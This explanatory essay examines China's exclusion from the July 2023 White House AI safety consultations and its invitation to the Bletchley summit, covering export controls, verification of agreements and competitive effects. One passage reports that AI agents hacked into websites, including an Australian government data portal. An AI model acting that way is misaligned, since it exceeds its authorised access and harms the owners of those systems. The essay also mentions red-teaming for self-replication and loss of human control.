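# Whether China should take part in international AI safety consultations, and what leaving it out does to competition

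## What it means to include a country in AI safety consultations

International consultations on AI safety are exchanges in which governments discuss how developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) should limit the harm their systems might do. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven American companies had made voluntary safety promises, and said that it had consulted twenty governments about them. China was not one of the twenty. The two questions here are whether China should take part in such exchanges, and whether American and allied developers lose ground to Chinese rivals when they accept rules that China has not joined. Both are needlessly hard to discuss because "including China" can mean anything from a telephone line between governments to inspectors in a data centre, and "losing ground" can mean at least four things.

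### Frontier AI and harm across borders

The rules in question mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a model general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks. In November 2023, the governments that met at Bletchley Park in England defined frontier models as those that match or exceed "today's most advanced models" (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). That line moves as the technology improves, so a developer some months behind the leaders is, strictly, not at the frontier, but its models can still be dangerous. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, noted that two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and it expected Chinese models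 to have comparable abilities soon.

The main thing a developer owns after training a model is its weights, the numbers the model learned. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model, and the developer has no practical way to recall a copy. For this reason, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (fact sheet, 21 July 2023) described weights as "the most essential part of an AI system" and included a promise to invest in protecting unreleased weights from hackers and disloyal staff. That promise is a safety guideline, meaning any stated rule of conduct for AI developers, voluntary or binding, that is meant to reduce harm. Most are still voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated their own plans for managing frontier risks in 2025, and only a few jurisdictions that had begun to turn such practices into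 law.

A badly secured model can cause harm outside the country that built it. A criminal abroad can rent access to the model or obtain its weights. An agent, a model that carries out tasks online by itself, can also reach systems in another country without anyone telling it to. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the article, says that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

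The governments at Bletchley concluded that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature", though a country can deal with much of AI's effect on its labour market on its own. The argument for including China rests on harms that cross borders, such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and systems that escape human control. Rivals can share an interest in preventing these. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

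### Four degrees of inclusion

At the lowest degree of inclusion, a government is *informed*, meaning that it receives information but has no say over any rule. The line for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 is an example. Each side would warn the other of a serious incident, but neither would have to change how its companies build models. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, raised two open questions about the line in comments carried by The Straits Times: what counts as an incident, which could be anything from the theft of a model to a market crash, and who would answer the line in each capital. On 13 November, VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent's latest remarks had left it unclear whether the line was working.

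A *consulted* government gives its views on a text, and the drafters decide whether to use them. China has this role in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science that grew out of the Bletchley meeting. China was among more than thirty countries and international organisations that nominated members of the report's advisory panel. The panel gave "technical feedback only", and the writers kept full discretion over the content. A consultation can also include China without the United States, which does not appear in the report's printed list of nominating countries.

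A *signatory* puts its name to the text. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with the 27 other governments present and the European Union, as Computer Weekly reported. The signatories resolved to identify risks of shared concern and to build policies against them, while recognising that their approaches might differ with "national circumstances". The declaration has no clause that lets signatories check on one another. A country can also sign without having helped draft the text, as New Zealand did in October 2024, almost a year after the others had settled the wording. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that on the summit's second day a smaller group of ten countries and the European Union, which did not include China, backed plans to test new models together with the companies that make them. Saying that China "was included at Bletchley" therefore leaves unclear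 whether it joined only the declaration or the testing plans as well.

The most demanding degree is to be a *party to verification*. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, define verification as checking that all parties follow the rules they agreed on. For large AI projects they divide the job in two. Inspectors would have to establish that the computing work a developer declares is what the developer claims and meets the rules, and also that nobody is doing undeclared work, for instance in a hidden data centre. The authors describe six sources of evidence:

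- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that record measurements such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The last three need little new technology, though how well they would work is uncertain. According to the paper, a determined state will probably be able to get round the other three until research has made substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful about the near term, because physical inspections of data centres can often stand in for missing technology. But inspections are politically difficult, since a government would have to let a rival's inspectors in.

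The United States and China have no arrangement of this kind for AI models. The nearest working example concerns chips. Under its export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and related technology to China, the United States checks whether foreign buyers are what they claim to be, and it needs the host government's cooperation to do so. According to *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which is in charge of the controls, if the host government's inaction blocks a check for 60 days, the bureau puts the buyer on a list of unverified parties. After a further 60-day process, it can move the buyer to the Entity List, which restricts access to American technology. The host country never agreed to this rule, and the verification runs in only one direction.

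The usual worries about including China apply to different degrees of inclusion. Someone who fears espionage has little reason to oppose an incident line but good reason to oppose shared inspections. The three lower degrees hardly help someone who fears unilateral restraint, where one side slows down or adds safeguards and its rivals do not. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, and signing a declaration does not create that trust. So a person can consistently want an incident line with Beijing and oppose inspections, or think a declaration nearly worthless and an inspected agreement very valuable.

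### Whom the drafters ask and whom the rule binds

Being consulted about a rule is also different from being bound by it. In July 2023 the White House consulted twenty governments about promises that applied only to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It was unclear how binding the promises were even on those companies. Quartz pointed out on the day of the announcement that nobody had explained how anyone would enforce them or how the seven companies were chosen.

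If the White House had also consulted China, Beijing would have been the twenty-first government to comment, but that alone would not have committed any Chinese developer to the promises. A Chinese company could also have made the same promises without any government consulting Beijing.

The Commerce Department "briefed and consulted" close allies and partners on the chip controls. The controls bind exporters, including some firms outside the United States whose products fall under American jurisdiction. China, the country they were designed to affect, was neither a consulted partner nor a party to them.

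The complaint that "our companies follow rules and theirs do not" is about who is bound by rules, so consulting another government would not resolve it. Consultation could still matter indirectly if governments were more willing to apply a text at home after helping to shape it. That prediction needs evidence from actual cases.

### What a competitive edge consists of

The fear of losing an edge has had political effects. Baker and colleagues cite 2024 reporting that technology lobbyists appeared to have reversed a push for regulation in the US Congress by arguing that strict safety rules would hand America's "AI edge" to China. They add that the Chinese government also backed away from stricter proposals, amid talk that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security. An edge in this sense combines several advantages, which are best considered separately because a given guideline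 may affect only one of them.

When people talk about competition in AI, they usually mean speed, or how soon a developer can build and release a more capable model. Speed is also an aim of American policy. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then National Security Advisor, said the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain key technologies. Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls on Semiconductor and Supercomputer Items* (2022) connects that phrase to the chip controls of the following month. A guideline can delay a product if it requires testing before release, but a requirement to research bias and discrimination need not cause any delay.

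However, research of that kind, outside testers and better cybersecurity all require money, staff and computing power that a rival could devote to improving its models. A duty that is trivial for a very large company can be heavy for a small one, so a guideline may shift the competitive balance among American developers as well as between them and Chinese ones.

Secrecy means keeping from rivals what they would like to know, above all weights, code, data and training methods. Guidelines pull both ways on it. The July 2023 promises had companies share information about managing risks with one another and with governments, which gives some secrecy up, and also had them guard their weights, which protects it. Secrecy is also the part that China's participation could affect directly, whatever the guideline demands. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*,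 *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025)

According to one study of the risks of cooperating on AI safety, evaluating models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities involves sensitive security information, which could leak to the other side. Joint research might also help a rival make its own models more capable.

A country can make market access, the right to sell there, conditional on following its safety rules. Article 20 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) directs the authorities to take technical measures against foreign AI services that break Chinese rules. A developer that meets such requirements gains customers. Similarly, Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how foreign buyers use chips, it might replace some sweeping bans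 with narrower rules, and American companies could sell more.

Whether American developers would benefit from China accepting the same guideline also depends on which part is at issue. Speed and cost matter relative to competitors, so a delay or expense that falls on everyone does less harm to any one developer's position. Market access depends on the laws of the customers' country, which a Chinese signature on an international text would not necessarily change.

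### The setting in mid-2023

By July 2023 the United States had been restricting China's access to AI hardware for nine months. The rules of 7 October 2022 limited China's ability to obtain advanced computing chips, develop and maintain supercomputers, and manufacture advanced semiconductors. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave military uses, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses as its reasons, and an official also mentioned China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030. Suppliers to Chinese-owned factories making chips beyond set technical thresholds faced a "presumption of denial" when they applied for licences, and Americans needed a licence to support production at certain Chinese plants. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023) describes how Washington closed loopholes in October 2023. In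 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) opened the way for case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Washington tightened the controls again on 16 November 2026, this time against Chinese firms that use American chips remotely. The two governments have kept talking despite the restrictions. Three days after the November change, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, by the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, promised more cooperation on AI.

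China issued binding rules on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, audio or video, shortly before the White House published its list. The interim measures are dated 10 July 2023, eleven days before the list, and took effect on 15 August. Their stated purpose is to promote the technology's "healthy development and regulated use" while preserving national security and the public interest and protecting the rights of citizens and organisations. They apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China, and exempt research and development that has not reached the public. Quartz noted that Beijing had softened some restrictions since its April draft, which suggests that Chinese officials, like officials elsewhere, were weighing control against innovation. China also declared an interest in helping to write international rules on generative AI through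 Article 6, which encourages participation on an equal and mutually beneficial footing.

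## The White House consultations of July 2023

The July fact sheet names the twenty governments in a single sentence near the end, after the companies' promises. The White House wrote that it would work with "allies and partners" on an international framework for AI and had already consulted these governments on the promises. It listed them alphabetically, without distinguishing allies from partners. The table groups them by region and by whether they have a working defence treaty with the United States, through NATO or in the Pacific.

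| Region | Treaty ally | Other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Europe | France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, United Kingdom | |
| Asia and Pacific | Australia, Japan, Philippines, South Korea | India, New Zealand, Singapore |
| Americas | Canada | Brazil, Chile, Mexico |
| Middle East | | Israel, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | | Kenya, Nigeria |

Ten of the twenty are treaty allies in this sense, including every member of the Group of Seven (G7) large industrial democracies besides the United States itself. Israel and New Zealand have close ties to the American military but no working treaty. The remaining eight are looser partners. India, for example, avoids formal alliances and buys weapons from Russia.

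If the White House had chosen which governments to consult by their weight in AI, the list would have looked different. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), published three days after the announcement by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, annotates the fact sheet line by line. Tim Fist, one of the annotators, thought that the seven American signatories already included most of the companies able to build frontier systems, so few of the consulted governments probably had a frontier developer of their own. Some mattered for other reasons. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But Kenya and Chile had no comparable role, and Taiwan, which manufactures most of those chips, was not on the list. Fist's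 colleague Bill Drexel described the United States and China as home to the world's most advanced AI ecosystems, and by that measure China would have been the first government to consult.

The European Union was also missing from the list, although four of its member states were on it. PYMNTS's *What's Missing from America's AI Safety Pledge?*, an article in the financial trade press, noted the absence of Brussels and China together. But the EU had its own channel to Washington. On 31 May, the EU and the United States had announced that they would soon publish a voluntary AI code of conduct, in the hope of common standards among democracies while China made rapid gains, according to The Times of Israel's *EU, US prepare common code of conduct on artificial intelligence*. Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that the code would be open to "all like-minded countries", NDTV reported. Absence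 from the list of twenty is therefore weak evidence that Washington was not talking to a government. The fact sheet's only other reference that could cover China was a general remark that the United States was discussing AI with the United Nations and its members.

### What is known about the consultation

Little is public about how the White House consulted other governments. In July it said that it had "already consulted on" the voluntary commitments with twenty governments, which would fit a courtesy call about a finished text. On 12 September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) listed the same twenty as having been consulted "in developing these commitments", which suggests earlier and more serious involvement. But neither fact sheet gives the dates of the consultations, the rank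 of the officials involved, or any government's comments, so it is impossible to tell whether the twenty governments changed the text.

Other accounts add almost nothing. Lewis Brisbois' *White House Announces Voluntary Commitments Of Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, reported that the White House had been consulting "a number of allied nations" and found the discussions encouraging. The firm named no official as its source. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023), mentioned only "a number of countries".

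No official seems to have publicly explained the choice of governments. Nathaniel Fick, then the US ambassador-at-large for cyberspace, came closest in an interview for VOA's *US Works With Artificial Intelligence Companies to Mitigate Risks*, which described Washington as working with "at least 20 countries" on safeguards. Asked about competition with China, Fick said he expected Beijing to handle AI as it handles other technology, from the top down and with little regard for open expression. He also argued that a government that controls the flow of information will find it harder to keep an innovative edge. In the excerpts VOA published, he did not connect these opinions to the choice of governments. Any explanation of China's absence must therefore be inferred from the texts and from officials' remarks on related subjects.

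### The eight commitments and the models they covered

The complete wording is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which is more specific than the fact sheet and in places narrower. The first promise was to "red-team" models, which means having people attack them in order to find dangerous behaviour. Companies would use outside experts as well as their own staff, and would look at several abilities in particular:

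- lowering the barriers to biological, chemical and radiological weapons
- finding and exploiting security flaws in software
- using tools and other systems, including to control physical equipment
- making copies of themselves

Bias and discrimination were also on the list. The companies' second promise was to share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, through a forum they would join or set up. Five days later, four of the seven launched one, the Frontier Model Forum, as Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien of the research organisation GovAI describe in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. Amazon, Inflection and Meta were not founding members.

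On security, the companies promised to store unreleased model weights in a secure environment and limit access to employees whose jobs required it. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, for example by paying bounties.

The remaining four came under the heading of trust. Companies would develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated sound and images, though not for text. They would publish a report with every significant new model, covering its safety tests, limitations and unsuitable uses. They would give priority to research on bias, privacy and other risks to society. They would also build advanced AI to help with problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer. This last promise hardly restrains anyone. The commentator Harold Godsoe wrote at the time in *US Voluntary AI Rules* that a cynic could take it as "a license to blast ahead on building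 anything at all".

An opening scope clause limited any promise that mentioned particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The clause affected five of the eight promises: red-teaming, protecting weights, rewarding outside reports, watermarking and publishing reports. On the day the companies signed, those five covered no model that the public could use. Fist pointed out that they would also exclude any later system that only equalled GPT-4, and probably specialised systems without GPT-4's breadth.

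The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the clause would cover more and more models as the technology improved. If it means the day a new model appears, the clause would cover only a model that takes the lead, and those five promises would not apply to a company that always came second.

In September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the clause to cover models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment", which gave each company its own threshold. The new signatories were Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Several of them were not trying to beat GPT-4, so the July clause might never have applied to anything they built. That may explain the change, though the White House gave no reason. Other edits softened the text. Red-teamers had to consider the listed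 dangers only "where relevant" to the model's capabilities and use, and companies would share information only as far as privacy law and their contracts allowed.

The change affects what joining would have meant for a Chinese company. A developer whose models trailed GPT-4 could have signed the July text and, if the meaning of "current" changed as the market advanced, carried on much as before. The September text would have covered its next model if that was its best so far. Anyone who complained in the summer of 2023 that Chinese developers had not accepted the American promises was therefore partly complaining about duties that might not have applied to developers behind the frontier.

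### Why China may have been left out

The simplest explanation is that the White House consulted friendly governments and never considered including China, a rival. Washington did not regard Beijing as one of its "allies and partners" in July 2023. In *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly*, published days after the announcement, Blinken and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo set out the plan for spreading the promises abroad. They wanted AI governance to follow "democratic values and those who embrace them" and warned that AI might become a tool of authoritarians, but they did not name China.

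Domestic politics also discouraged consulting China. In the week of the announcement, the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China wrote to American venture capital firms demanding an account of their investments in Chinese AI and chip companies. On 9 August the president signed an order to curb such investment. *Summer of AI Action*, a timeline from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, lists the order alongside that summer's safety measures. An administration preparing that order would have had trouble defending a decision to consult Beijing on American companies' promises.

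This explanation fits the list better than any other, but "partners" describes the countries on it more accurately than "democratic values" does. The United Arab Emirates, which was included, is a monarchy without competitive national elections. All twenty countries did, however, have a tolerable relationship with Washington. The administration also did not permanently rule out discussing AI rules with China, so any friends-only rule applied just to the July consultations. In November 2023, after Biden and Xi had met, deputy national security adviser Anne Neuberger included "what are the rules for artificial intelligence" among the subjects on which the two countries could work together, according to VOA's *White House Hopes to Lead Global Charge in 'Promise, Peril'*.

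The July promises bound only American companies, so Washington did not need China's consent. This does not explain why China was left out, because Washington did not need consent from Nigeria or the Philippines either, and it consulted both. The explanation has to account for why the administration consulted any other country.

Blinken and Raimondo gave a reason for consulting other governments when they wrote that the administration would "expand and internationalise" the promises. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, also called the promises a model for other governments to follow. If the purpose was to find governments that might copy the text, the legal argument rests on a judgement that Beijing would not copy it, or that its copying would not be worth the trouble of asking. That judgement was open to challenge. The Washington Times (2023) observed on the day that the promises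 did nothing directly about developers in hostile countries such as Russia and China. Godsoe wrote that all the leading AI companies had signed "except Baidu", the Chinese search company. For anyone worried about dangerous models from any country, the absence of Chinese developers was a reason to talk to their government.

By September, foreign companies could evidently make the commitments too, at least if they came from countries the White House had already consulted. The eight new signatories included Stability, which was based in London, and Cohere, which had started in Toronto. *U.S. Leads Global Efforts in AI Governance and Trust*, an account sympathetic to the administration, counts one of the eight as foreign-based.

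The third explanation concerns theft. The promise to protect model weights mentions no country, but officials had China in mind. Ee and O'Brien report that Paul Nakasone, the head of the National Security Agency, and Fick had warned that adversaries such as China might steal leading companies' models. They also report that the government had already briefed AI companies on the danger. According to The Washington Times, Google had privately told lawmakers in May that its research was becoming vulnerable to China. Drexel read the promise as a response to Chinese espionage and advised companies to expect elaborate attempts.

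The timing was also bad. *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, a New York Times report carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, describes a hack that Microsoft had been dealing with the week before the ceremony. The Chinese government had organised it, and the targets were the private emails of US officials who worked on China. The intruders had somehow obtained one of Microsoft's most closely guarded keys, and Microsoft was one of the seven companies promising to keep its model weights safe. When Biden finished speaking at the White House, a reporter asked him about the Chinese hacking, and he walked out without replying, according to the press pool's account at The American Presidency Project.

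The awkwardness of asking China's opinion of a promise intended partly to stop Chinese spies explains China's exclusion less well than it seems to. The White House published the whole text, and the paragraph on weights contains nothing a thief could use. Companies also had commercial reasons to guard weights that had cost tens of millions of dollars to produce. The promise covered only unreleased weights, and Meta had published its Llama 2 model the same week, so anyone in China could download it without stealing anything. Paul Scharre, also of CNAS, noted that a version without safeguards was online within a day.

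The information-sharing promise strengthens the security worry, because under it companies would also work closely with governments, "including the U.S. government". If consulting China had been the first step towards including it among those governments, American companies might eventually have had to tell Chinese officials which attacks worked on their models. But the twenty governments were not included to that degree, and the White House could have addressed the worry by asking for China's views and going no further.

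Only the first of these explanations distinguishes China from all twenty countries on the list. The argument from consent applies equally to all of them. Fear of theft probably made it harder to propose an exception for China, but a list of allies and partners would have left China out even without that fear.

### Reactions to the omission

Few people outside China commented on its absence from the consultations, and most who did mentioned it in a single sentence. American coverage on the day of the announcement was mainly about whether voluntary promises would restrain anyone. The New York Times reported that the promises would not hinder the development of the companies' technologies, and that the "bigger problem" was how to stop China and other competitors from getting hold of American AI programs. By that account, the promises gave Chinese rivals little advantage.

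The CNAS annotators said little about the list itself and disagreed about what to do next. Noah Greene doubted that slow international organisations could set useful standards, and suggested that American diplomats might do better to seek norms agreed between two countries, such as the United States and China. Drexel thought that the two countries' different values would make wider cooperation harder. Michael Depp noted that, despite all the conversations with the twenty countries, governments outside the United States had yet to issue similar promises. Only three days had passed since the announcement, too few to judge the eventual effect of the consultations, but his observation is a reason not to assume that a government consulted on a text will apply it.

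The sharpest reaction came from Chinese state media. On 27 July, China Daily's editorial *US rushing to turn AI into a new weapon* (2023) attacked the article by Blinken and Raimondo, noted that "China is not mentioned", and accused Washington of leading on AI governance in order to weaponise the technology. It agreed with the article that the world would need to cooperate to use AI safely, but said such cooperation had to be "truly inclusive". The editorial shows that the omission was easy to use as propaganda, but it is not evidence that Beijing would have taken part if asked.

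### The forums the list pointed towards

The White House presented the promises as support for three international efforts, each led by one of the consulted governments. India chaired the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that China had not joined. Japan led the Hiroshima process, in which the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) worked on AI with the European Union. TechCentral reported that the G7 had begun the process in May 2023. The United Kingdom was preparing a summit on AI safety.

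The Hiroshima process produced the most direct successor to the July promises. On 30 October 2023 the G7 and the EU published an eleven-point voluntary code for companies developing the most advanced systems. Like the White House text, it asked companies to test their models for a range of risks, improve their cybersecurity and use watermarks (Sifted, *G7 countries agree voluntary AI code of conduct*, 2023). *U.S. Leads Global Efforts* presents the code as an expanded, international version of the American promises. Inflection AI, one of the original signatories, also connected the two in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*.

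The G7 process did not include the same governments as the July consultations. The EU was a full participant, although the White House had not named it among the governments it consulted. Fourteen of the twenty governments consulted in July were outside the G7 and had no seat when it settled the code that October. The United States said it was still trying to persuade more countries and companies to accept the code, so a country outside the G7 could adopt the rules later, but only after others had finished the text.

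China was not a member of the G7 or the Global Partnership, but it is a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council, which had held its first high-level briefing on AI three days before the White House ceremony. The British government, not Washington, chose the guests for the British summit, and it decided to invite China.

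## The Bletchley Park summit, to which China was invited

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the summit in June 2023 on a visit to the United States. His government first described it as a meeting of "like-minded countries", the Financial Times reported, which would have kept China out, as the White House list did. By August British officials were keen to invite China, but Japan had told them it would not support this, according to a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei relayed by Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Japan, which chaired the G7 that year, thought the G7 should reach some agreement of its own before bringing China into top-level talks.

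Japan may not have been alone in objecting. Air Street Press, a venture capital firm's publication that opposed the invitation, cited reports that the United States and the EU had also objected. If they did, they gave way, because Vice President Kamala Harris and the president of the European Commission both attended. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that he presumed Sunak had secured American consent.

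James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, said on a visit to Beijing on 30 August that isolating China would be a mistake, according to China Daily's *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023). He confirmed the invitation in September, during a row over alleged Chinese spying in Parliament. Iain Duncan Smith, a former leader of Cleverly's party, had just said that engaging with China "only makes us look weak", HuffPost UK reported. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told the Financial Times that the government was still "working through" how much of the summit China would see.

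China's attendance stayed in doubt until shortly before the summit. On 17 October the United States tightened its chip controls, and the next day Xi Jinping launched his own AI governance initiative. Dowden confirmed on 26 October that China had accepted the invitation, but said he would wait and see whether its officials came, according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023). Four days later Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) suggested that China was keeping open the option of withdrawing at the last minute because of the new controls. It also pointed to a self-interested British motive for inviting China, since several G7 leaders were expected to stay away and a Chinese delegation would make the summit, and Britain's claim to lead on AI governance, look more important.

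### The case for the invitation

The government's main argument was that rules for dangerous AI cannot work if a leading AI power ignores them. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, said there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all such powers. Cleverly made a national security argument in VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*, saying that Britain could not keep its public safe if it excluded one of the leading nations in AI. UK Parliament's *China* (2023) records a written answer of 17 October that repeated Cleverly's words and named the government's concerns, including the misuse of frontier AI for biological or cyber attacks.

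In Hüsch's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a collection of expert comments, Huw Roberts, an associate fellow of the defence think tank RUSI, described the gap that leaving China out would create. If Western governments agreed on measures to stop AI systems from giving out information useful for a biological attack, but China was not part of the agreement, an attacker could ask a Chinese system instead. Jonathan Berry, Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, made the point more broadly in City A.M.'s *UK minister*, saying that a Chinese method of ensuring safety and a separate one for everybody else "would not be safe".

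This is a strong argument for wanting safeguards in Chinese models but a weaker one for inviting China to the summit, because attending would not bind any Chinese developer, and Beijing could require safeguards without attending. Sunak conceded some of this with the phrase "at least trying". Martin defended the invitation by arguing that excluding China would do nothing to prevent or slow its development of AI, so in his view the invitation was worth making even if it accomplished little.

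A second argument for inviting China was that the summit might be the only chance to bring it into productive talks. Garfinkel and Heim report in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* that several participants held this view at a small expert workshop on the summit's aims, which GovAI ran without government involvement. The G7, the OECD (a club of mostly rich market economies) and meetings called by Washington would leave China out by default, and the United Nations might be too unwieldy to make progress. Participants also thought that Chinese AI policy had a "plasticity" that would not last, because Beijing would have more to defend as it wrote its own rules and issued its own statements. It would be readier to adopt a framework it could see as partly its own.

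One participant disagreed, and thought China should stay out because other guests might lose their enthusiasm, the talks might turn quarrelsome, and some subjects would be hard to discuss with Chinese officials in the room. Garfinkel and Heim replied that smaller side meetings could solve some of these problems, and Britain later did something similar.

The warning about a single chance now looks wrong. China attended the next summit and signed a declaration at the one after that. It could also take part in the first session of a UN dialogue on AI governance, for which the United Nations convened all 193 member states in Geneva in the summer of 2026 (Brookings, 2026). Plasticity is harder to judge because nobody can observe how Beijing would have behaved if Britain had left it out. It is also unclear how far China could see itself as a co-author at Bletchley, because neither the declaration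 nor the British chair's summary records which government proposed which words.

### The case against it

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to ask him to withdraw the invitation. In *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*, Horsfall quotes her view that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit. Air Street Press cited a precedent, arguing that China was still violating market-opening promises it made when it joined the World Trade Organisation in 2001.

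Horsfall accepted that Truss might well be right about compliance but still supported the invitation as a way to build agreement on what the risks are. In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), Robert Trager of Oxford University recalled that the United States and the Soviet Union were on bad terms when they agreed on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. That treaty was chiefly about stopping other countries from getting the bomb, and neither superpower had to trust the other to disarm. The comparison is therefore most useful where both rivals want to keep something from third parties, and less useful for a rule that would slow the rivals themselves.

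Bill Drexel, who had annotated the White House promises for CNAS that summer, doubted that even narrow cooperation would work. American diplomats had told him that China "chronically subordinates" shared problems, such as climate change and space debris, to its wider contest with the United States. His complaint is more specific than Truss's, since a government that keeps all its promises can still withhold cooperation until it gets something unrelated in return.

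Truss also argued that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control, and that the 2020 decision to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G networks should have guided the guest list. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* (2023) notes that Dowden, who was now defending the invitation, was the minister behind that decision. His two positions are compatible, because attending a two-day conference does not give a delegation the lasting foothold in infrastructure that a company gains by supplying equipment for a phone network.

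Japan wanted like-minded countries to agree among themselves first. Roberts answered that they were already doing so in the G7, the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership on AI, and that a forum without China made least sense for frontier AI. The G7 also met Japan's condition, if only just, by publishing its code for AI developers on 30 October, two days before the summit opened.

Air Street Press made the same case on different grounds. Even experts in democracies could not agree whether global governance should prevent catastrophes, set standards for fair use or widen access to AI, so adding a motivated adversary who knew what it wanted seemed "reckless". Martin's account of the first day supports the claim that experts were divided. He found a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" between people who feared human extinction, optimists who thought the dangers overblown, and those,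 like himself, who saw a series of separate and manageable security problems. But his examples of the disagreement are Western, so they do not show that China added to it. Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, had made the case about extinction before the summit, and Meta sent its chief AI scientist and Nick Clegg to argue for optimism.

Critics also feared that China would weaken whatever the summit produced. Air Street Press described years of Chinese efforts to move decisions on internet standards into the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency where only governments can vote. It also described the first World Internet Conference, which China hosted, where the organisers pushed a draft communiqué under delegates' hotel doors after midnight and wanted comments by eight in the morning. The second example is mostly evidence of what a host can do, and Britain hosted the Bletchley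 summit.

The remaining worry was that Chinese officials would learn something useful. Some British lawmakers questioned whether Beijing belonged in meetings about sensitive technology. Camrose replied that the summit would cover safety and "absolutely not" the advance of the technology, which Britain would share only with allies. But the two are hard to separate completely, because safety tests for weapons-related abilities also involve secrets. Information could also flow from China to other countries. Cui Hongjian, of the China Institute of International Studies, told Global Times that the invitation would let Britain and others learn about China's progress and how it makes its rules.

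Drexel raised the possibility that taking part in safety talks might give China time to work on its own AI. If China's leaders came to believe that export controls had made it impossible to keep pace, they might also push for strict international safety rules to hold American developers back. The declaration could not have served that purpose, since it restricts nobody's development. The suspicion would matter more for an agreement that did limit development.

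### Who came, and what happened on the second day

Wu Zhaohui, vice-minister of science and technology, led a delegation that included people from the foreign ministry, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent, according to Reuters. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) also lists Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, as a guest. Baidu was not on the list, although its Ernie Bot was the nearest Chinese equivalent to ChatGPT at the time.

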